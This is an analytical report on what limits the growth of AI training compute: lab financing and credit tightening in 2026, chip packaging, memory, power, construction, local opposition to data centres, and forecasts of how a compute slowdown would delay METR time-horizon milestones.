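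Lenders' caution can also make a delay worse. The neocloud Nscale has a $45 billion agreement with Anthropic, which can withdraw if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000. A delay would therefore weaken the contract Nscale relies on to borrow, and a shortage of money could then delay the project further. Anthropic and Microsoft account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, so it has few other customers to reassure lenders.

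CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for shorter periods. If rents fall when those contracts expire, CoreWeave will still owe the full lease payments. If it went bankrupt, its creditors would have a strong incentive to keep its working data centres running for paying customers. Sites still under construction are more vulnerable because they need new funding before they can earn revenue.

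OpenAI is probably more exposed to these problems than Anthropic. It depends on Oracle, SB Energy and CoreWeave for much of its planned capacity, and all three were under financial strain in the autumn. Anthropic's largest suppliers are Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Its agreements with Nscale and the neocloud Lambda are together worth about a tenth of the $900.9 billion in its prospectus.

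### How Epoch AI's argument held up

Anthropic's second Broadcom deal supports the core of Epoch AI's argument. It was nearly twice as large as the first, and a larger share of its debt had no guarantee, even though Broadcom announced it during the worst weeks of the tightening. Laboratories could still lease systems they could not afford to buy.

Guarantees from chip suppliers have become more important to AI funding. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, Blackstone and other firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and may guarantee up to $125 billion of it, about as much as its free cash flow over the previous year. Broadcom was also planning a deal to help OpenAI buy custom chips. But the guarantors and the borrowers depend on the same AI sales, so a collapse in demand would cut the guarantors' income just as lenders called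 on the guarantees. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI.

SB Energy's difficulties suggest that a laboratory's promise to pay is not enough to attract investors. Its contracts with OpenAI were worth far more than the capital it needed, but investors also had to believe that an inexperienced developer could finish the buildings and that OpenAI would still be able to pay years later. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* (2026) quotes Van Nieuwerburgh making a similar point, that OpenAI and Anthropic "generally lack comparable standalone credit profiles" to those of the hyperscalers.

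Epoch AI's prediction that financing would become cheaper has been the least accurate. Deals became larger, but financing became more expensive across the sector. A longer record of payments may eventually reassure lenders, as Epoch AI predicted, but in the autumn the volume of new debt mattered more. Goldman had warned in July that investors might soon hold as much hyperscaler debt as they wanted.

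The evidence up to early December therefore supports Epoch AI's view of laboratories with strong backers, but its critics' view of neoclouds and new developers. OpenAI remains the hardest case because its revenue is a large fraction of Anthropic's, but it relies more heavily on strained suppliers.

### Dearer, delayed or cancelled

Tighter credit can raise the price of capacity, delay it, or stop companies from building it, and each of these affects a laboratory's compute very differently.

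Higher borrowing costs were widespread by early December 2026, but they do little to slow growth. If the average interest rate on Anthropic's first TPU deal were 8% instead of 6%, the yearly payments would rise about 5%, from $8.2 billion to $8.6 billion. A laboratory with a fixed budget would then get about 5% fewer chips, a loss that a laboratory quadrupling its compute every year would make up in two weeks.

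Delays matter much more. If all of that laboratory's new capacity arrived six months late, it would have half its planned compute for those six months. Parekh reports a count of at least 47 large US data-centre projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned US pipeline is credible. Many of these projects ran into local opposition or a lack of power, so the count does not measure the effect of tighter credit. Firmus and SB Energy had shelved their share offerings, and Nebius still had to raise most of its money. That made further delays likely, but by early December any effect on working capacity was still hard to see.

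By then, there was no clear case of a leading laboratory permanently losing capacity because a supplier ran out of money. In the closest case, Microsoft reportedly withdrew from Nscale's first British data centre because the electricity grid may not deliver power there until the 2030s, although Nscale said their relationship was unchanged.

Much of the capacity at risk is not yet under contract. Fitch expects AI capex to peak in 2027 and companies to reconsider their spending for 2028 and 2029. Wells Fargo told clients that most investors expected a significant slowdown in 2028. If companies respond by ordering less in 2027, labs will have less compute two years later, even if nobody cancels a project.

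## Chips, power, construction time and public consent

A laboratory with enough money must still wait for other companies to make the chips, connect the electricity and finish the building. A training system cannot start work until the slowest of these jobs is done. Voters and state governments can also stop a project that has everything else it needs.

### Chip factories and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints circuits on silicon wafers in factories called fabs, then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Next, it joins the dies to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

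Both steps fell behind demand in 2026. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The Taiwanese news site TechNews reported that in July he said the shortage of leading-edge wafer capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined. By then TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much manufacturing equipment as it had first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

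TSMC is adding wafer capacity, with nearly 20 fab projects under way. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives opening dates for three of them: Tainan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and a second Tainan fab in the first half of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years and a new leading-edge fab four to five. A new fab approved today would therefore not add capacity until 2030 or 2031.

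Packaging capacity can grow faster. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. For 2026, Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 106,000 from the research firm TrendForce, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 by the end of the year. On these estimates, capacity has roughly doubled every year. For 2027, TrendForce reports a target of 227,000, while *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000.

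Even that would leave little spare capacity. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 over the year, it would average about 178,000. Packaging equipment takes up to eight or nine months to arrive, so TSMC has to order early to meet its target. Nvidia's newer chips also take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly needs three to four times as long as the previous generation, and Rubin may need up to seven times as long.

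Some of the work is moving to other companies. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its chips in the first half of 2027, and Google a year later. AsiaAI.FYI still expects packaging to be a bottleneck until at least 2028, and forecasts that TSMC's capacity will be 260,000 wafers a month that year.

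These shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin. Growth can also be uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

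### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips need a constant supply of data, which they get from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. A Blackwell chip has eight stacks. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all the HBM they could make until 2026. They were increasing output partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which is quicker than building new ones but reduces the supply of memory for other computers.

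Memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A memory shortage could explain the increase, but so could each chip carrying more memory. In 2024, an analyst firm predicted that production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would grow 45% a year until 2028. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, so either manufacturers have beaten that forecast or each unit of memory now supports much more computing.

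It is harder to predict when memory will become plentiful than when packaging will. If upgrading a memory plant takes as long as upgrading one of TSMC's fabs, a manufacturer that decided to expand in late 2026 would add output in late 2028.

### Electricity

A data centre can take power from the grid or generate its own. Epoch AI's 2024 study gave these typical waiting times in the United States:

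| What a company needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| New transmission line | About 10 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years |
| Large electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years to build |

Developers therefore look for sites that already have a grid connection, or they build gas plants next to the data centre. The cost rarely deters them. In 2024, a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100 chips it could power cost about $17,000 per kilowatt. Epoch AI expected power to become a larger share of the cost by 2030, because chip prices were falling faster than the chips' electricity use, but still thought developers could afford it.

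Anthropic's search for sites shows how scarce power has become. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said in September 2026 that there was "a huge shortage of the power and labor" needed for AI. The Indian Express reported that the company first looked for larger sites, then considered 200-megawatt ones, and later accepted some as small as 50 megawatts, with batteries and gas generators to supplement the grid. Anthropic also works with former cryptocurrency miners, who already have land and power connections.

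Epoch AI thought in 2024 that a determined buyer could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years, or by 2027 to 2029 if it started then. A Barron's column in Mint argued in November 2026 that the main obstacles had already shifted from equipment and energy to capital and politics. That may be true for neoclouds, which were struggling to borrow, but it is less convincing for Anthropic, which had plenty of money and was still looking for small sites with power.

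### Construction and the largest sites

Companies have built data centres faster than many people expected. xAI took 122 days to finish the first phase of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, a project that would normally take one to two years at that size. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that companies could build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less.

Epoch AI ranks sites by the power available for computing hardware, leaving out cooling and other overheads. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

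| Site | Main user or owner | Power for hardware | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | November 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, enlarged | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, enlarged | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
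| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

New Carlisle has the most power, but Colossus 2 has more computing capacity because its chips do more work per watt.

Skilled workers can be as scarce as equipment. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. The two companies eventually asked the local union for names of travelling electricians, even though hiring them would raise the cost.

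### Does every tenfold increase add a year?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that longer build times would slow the growth of compute even if investors were willing to pay for it. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They would rather fund a smaller increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each increase takes longer to build than the last, so investors have to wait longer before each decision.

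| A laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to do | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

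Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, which grows from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025 and, on its growth trend, would have a trillion-dollar system around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the longer waits.

The five-year delay depends on how the individual delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay reaching $1 trillion by less than two years. Epoch AI assumed that the delays accumulate, because investors wait for results before they fund the next increase. If the first tenfold increase took one year longer than the trend implies and the second took two years longer, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in about 2033, so a date of 2035 requires even longer delays. Epoch AI also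 acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

Construction since then has not fit the argument well. Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle's capital cost at about $35 billion, slightly above the range in which it expected projects to take two to three years. Yet the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. Epoch AI had cited Hyperion as a project that would not be ready until late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it in 2028. Abilene was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026 and has about 1.15, assuming cooling and other overheads add 40%, Epoch AI's usual allowance for such sites.

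Laboratories can also order several data centres at once, and ten sites take about as long to build as one if there are enough chips, workers and power equipment for all of them. Investors have not waited for results from each system. They can see a laboratory's revenue every quarter, and Anthropic signed contracts running to 2045 long before most of the capacity existed. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI had projected before accounting for any delays.

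The argument fits chip factories better. If OpenAI's annual spending kept tripling from $50 billion, it would pass $300 billion in 2028. Epoch AI thought new fabs would become necessary at that scale. TSMC would have had to start building those fabs in 2023 or 2024. It nearly doubled its equipment forecast in 2026, which suggests that it had not planned for so much demand.

The schedule for the largest sites also has a gap. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to pass Colossus 2 between July 2026 and October 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site to then reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s, followed by a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million in November 2027 and Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 3.9 million in October 2027 and 5.2 million in January 2028. The planned sites would be about seven months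 behind that trend in October but only three or four months behind by January. Companies could still narrow the gap by adding more chips to existing sites, as SpaceXAI has done at Colossus 2 since June.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. For each resource, it estimated the largest run that supplies would allow:

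| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

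Tokens are the words, parts of words or pieces of other media that a model processes. The last limit exists because a model learns in a sequence of updates, and each update takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many chips share the work. Developers can process more tokens in each update, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens add little. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

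Demand for power has since grown faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate was that the United States would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030, and that the largest developer could use about 8 of them for one training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts internally that its total capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. That capacity is for all of OpenAI's work, so a single run could not necessarily use 8 gigawatts by then.

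Chip packaging capacity grew about 100% a year, the top of the 30% to 100% range that Epoch AI expected. Epoch also assumed that wafers would be plentiful, because AI chips used only about 5% of the relevant TSMC capacity in 2024. But by 2026, wafers were short as well.

Three months later, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* revised the first study's estimate of delays within the computation. It estimated that moving data within and between chips would start to limit runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size the first study had considered feasible, and put the absolute limit on speed at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI thought developers might reach these limits in about three years but could overcome them by processing many more tokens in each update.

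Hyperion may test that. With the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a nine-month run, which is above the lower limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about six systems of that size for nine months, or three if the developer used 8-bit numbers and the chips ran twice as fast.

By 2025, Epoch AI was giving more weight to decisions by investors and governments. Its *AI in 2030* still found that growth could continue until 2030, but listed investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with shortages of chips and energy.

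### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run between data centres. Each site processes part of each batch, the group of examples that the model learns from before its next update. The sites then exchange their results and update their copies of the model together. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way.

The distance between data centres adds little delay to training. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting major US data centres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around it, and each update needs two trips, or about 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a far larger training run than anyone has planned.

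Sending the results takes longer. For a model with 16 trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, sending each update over a single fast network switch would take about 5 seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With many switches and newer equipment, Epoch AI thought the limit could rise to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. The fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

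OpenAI already has sites that it might combine for one training run. Abilene has the computing power of about 1 million H100s. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the two Fairwater sites OpenAI shares with Microsoft had the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s in Atlanta and 450,000 in Wisconsin. Using all three sites would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s, more than twice Abilene's capacity, but those chips would then be unavailable for experiments or customers. Splitting a run across sites relieves a local power shortage but doesn't add to the world's supply of chips.

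### Larger shares and longer runs

A laboratory's compute can also grow faster than chip production if the laboratory takes compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long buyers take to install their chips. The world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

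In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without anyone making another chip. But competition for existing chips raises prices, and Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices had risen about 30% that year.

The room for such gains may run out sooner than in Epoch AI's example, where OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% of the world's compute to 80% in about five years. If they keep quadrupling their compute each year while the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, that rise would take about three years. They would have half by the end of 2027 and 80% by late 2028. Getting much beyond half would be difficult, because five hyperscalers hold about 71% of the world's AI compute and use much of it for their own products and other customers.

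Longer training runs offer another temporary gain. A run twice as long performs twice as many operations on the same chips, but the developer has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, the value of a run that must finish on a given date is proportional to

length × e^(−*g* × length)

which is greatest when the length equals 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI assumes that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year and that price-performance improves 1.35-fold. That gives

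*g* = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year

1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer at the rate seen since 2020, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit depends heavily on how fast methods improve. It would be about 12 months if better methods only doubled the value of compute each year, and less than six months if they raised it sixfold.

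Extending a training run from 3.5 months to nine gives a one-time increase in compute. For a laboratory whose training compute grows fourfold a year, that increase equals only about eight months of growth. After that, the laboratory would need more or faster chips for each larger run.

### Public consent

Opposition to data centres grew in the United States during 2026, mainly over electricity bills, water and land. In July, New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared other states would follow. Texas paused grid approvals in August. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had long supported the industry, but by election day his message on data centres was indistinguishable from his opponent's.

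In the November elections, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Those states have 37% of planned US data-centre capacity, including 22.8% in Texas alone, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Voters in 38 local areas also considered at least 41 measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and approved nearly every proposed moratorium.

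Restrictions on data centers had support in both parties. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 94% of 34 winning candidates for governor supported regulation or restrictions, as did 78% of 393 winning candidates for Congress. About a third of the candidates for governor wanted bans or moratoriums, including half of the Democrats but only 8% of the Republicans. A national moratorium is unlikely while President Donald Trump can veto it, but states and local authorities control many of the permits.

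It is unclear how much the new governors will restrict data center construction. The National reported that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised a moratorium, but Mint reported that she would require more local control and concessions from owners for new permits and leave existing ones alone. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes her and the incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio as promising to re-examine the expansion. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, was considering rules on community support, water and energy disclosure, and who pays for power, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. OpenAI responded to the elections by publishing commitments to the communities where it builds and asking lawmakers for clear rules.

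Planned capacity gives a rough upper limit for the effect. If Texas allowed no new data centres to open for a year and companies could not build elsewhere, US additions would be about 23% lower. With new AI capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, that would cause a delay of about three and a half months. If all five states did the same, the delay would be about six months. In practice, a moratorium on new permits would hardly affect sites already under construction, so most of the lost capacity would be from 2028 onwards. Companies could also build more abroad. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates is due to reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s by January 2028, about twice as many as Abilene has now.

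## How slower compute growth delays capability milestones

If a laboratory's compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, its models will still improve, but they will reach any given level of ability later. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured ability by time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks and compares their success with the time skilled people need for the same work. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks.

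### From compute growth to horizon growth

Two things determine the horizon in this model: how much compute a laboratory puts into training, and how well its methods use that compute. Their product is effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for algorithmic progress. If new methods let a lab reach the same capability with half the compute, A doubles. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, A × C.

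It helps to measure growth in doublings per year, because the doublings of A and C then add up to the doublings of effective compute. If each doubling of effective compute adds γ doublings to the horizon,

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that better methods come from experiments, and that improvements get harder to find as methods get better:

growth of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

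E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. A can keep growing at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If a laboratory divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total, R. Combining the equations then gives the main result:

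growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R

If γ, λ and β stay the same, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues treated γ as constant because METR's horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates up to 2025, which could not have happened in this model if γ had been changing.

The paper puts γ at about 0.454 and λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so the two terms in front of R multiply to 0.89. If a lab's research compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, the horizon would double about 1.8 times a year, or once every seven months. METR measured the same pace for 2019–2025. The agreement is weak evidence because the two values come from different data and both are uncertain.

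Two steady trends over the same years cannot show that one caused the other. Research staff and revenue also grew, and a straight line against calendar time would fit the horizons just as well. The causal claim therefore depends on the assumptions behind the equations and on a separate test of γ.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If a developer trains models of several sizes with the same methods, A stays fixed and only C changes. A plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should then be a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also had results from METR's own tasks, though the testing was less careful than METR's usual testing.

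A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, training compute explained 90.6% of the variation in horizon. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute without changing methods lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

The largest models did worse than the fitted line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights on the same text, so the larger ones got more compute but no more data. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute needed to produce an equally good model with the best balance of model size and data. This raised the line's R² to 0.949, though a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 0.972.

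The data points span about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but they come from only two model families, neither of them reasoning models. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

### The forecast, and why harder milestones slip further

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues did not need separate values for γ, λ and β. They used the ratio between past growth in OpenAI's horizons and past growth in its compute:

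future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, total compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. After 2030, the forecast keeps growth at the 2029–2030 rate.

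| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delays get longer because models reach easier milestones before the slowdown, or soon after it starts, and must cover more of the distance to harder ones at the slower pace. If horizon growth falls to a fraction *s* of its earlier rate, then

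delay = time the old trend would still have needed when growth slowed × (1 ÷ *s* − 1)

Halving growth doubles the remaining time to a milestone, so one that was a year away when the slowdown began arrives a year late, and one that was three years away arrives three years late. Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay just as requiring longer tasks does, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon and has further to grow.

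The published delays imply that the assumed slowdown cuts horizon growth to a little under 40% of its earlier pace. At a seven-month doubling time, going from one-week to one-month tasks takes 14 months, but in the forecast it takes about two years longer. The percentage is approximate because the published figures are in whole years.

### METR's trend since 2025

Horizons have grown faster since the paper appeared. In January 2026 METR (2026) still put the doubling time at 196 days, or about seven months, but that figure is an average over the whole series back to 2019. The faster recent pace is visible in the horizons that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists for successive leading models. The last column below is calculated from those horizons.

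| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months at the low end of the interval and 2.1 months at the high end.

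In May 2026 METR said that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The new set includes much longer tasks, but METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone, so the problem in measuring long horizons is now uncertain task lengths rather than too few hard tasks.

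### From 16 hours to a month of work

Suppose a laboratory's best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

At four months per doubling, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate, this climb takes about 14 months. If compute growth halves at the outset and time-horizon growth halves with it, each doubling takes eight months and the climb takes 27. At the older seven-month pace, the same slowdown would have stretched the climb from 24 months to 47. Halving growth therefore causes a shorter delay when progress is faster.

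The table extends the example to other milestones. Its last column uses Nesov's plateau, with compute growth falling from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold.

| From 16 hours to | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 5 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 14 months | 27 months | 51 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 105 months |

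If METR's November estimate is right, models have already reached the first of these milestones. Starting from 40-hour tasks, they would reach month-long tasks in about eight months if the doubling time is four months, or in 16 months if compute growth halves now. Without a slowdown, they would reach year-long tasks by about October 2028, before Nesov expected spending to level off. On the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used, models would not have reached even month-long tasks until 2029.

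OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since September 2025. If it can carry them out despite the autumn's tighter credit, AI will reach more milestones before the slowdown. But only the growth rate matters in this model, so if spending levels off after a larger build-up, the slowdown will be sharper.

### When the milestone is real work

These dates apply to tasks like METR's, which are well defined and easy to check. METR (2026) warned that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon to that model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The best engineers would also finish METR's tasks faster than the professionals it timed, so a task rated at one month on METR's scale may take a laboratory's own staff less time.

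Two laboratories have published results on their employees' actual tasks, and the time horizons are much shorter than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon at a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's data were 33 times higher than that figure.

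A 33-fold gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months, or in 40 if compute growth halved. A slowdown therefore causes a longer delay if the milestone is a month of real research rather than a month-long benchmark task.

There is little evidence on how fast these real-work horizons are growing. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. At that level of reliability, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. But Naam found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than projected from METR's chart. If real-work horizons are growing more slowly, closing the gap will take longer than 20 months even if compute growth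 doesn't slow.

### Whether compute still buys the same improvement

The recent acceleration in horizons casts doubt on the model's central assumption that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, with no sign of speeding up when horizons did. At that rate compute doubles twice a year, so a seven-month horizon doubling time gives 0.86 horizon doublings per compute doubling, while a four-month doubling time gives 1.5. Either each doubling of compute began to extend horizons further, or something other than compute was contributing.

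One explanation for the acceleration is the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that on three of four capability measures, the best fit was a separate trend for these models, which showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. OpenAI's first reasoning models probably used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. They can no longer do this once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that a 3.5-month doubling pace will prove temporary and slow significantly in 2026–2027. METR's November update shows no such slowing yet.

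The main equation leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues added it in an appendix, using estimates from OpenAI in which labour counts about twice as much as compute in producing better methods. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%, and the horizon would take about 25 months instead of 27 to rise from 16 hours to a month of work. If OpenAI also hired more slowly, the original result would roughly hold.

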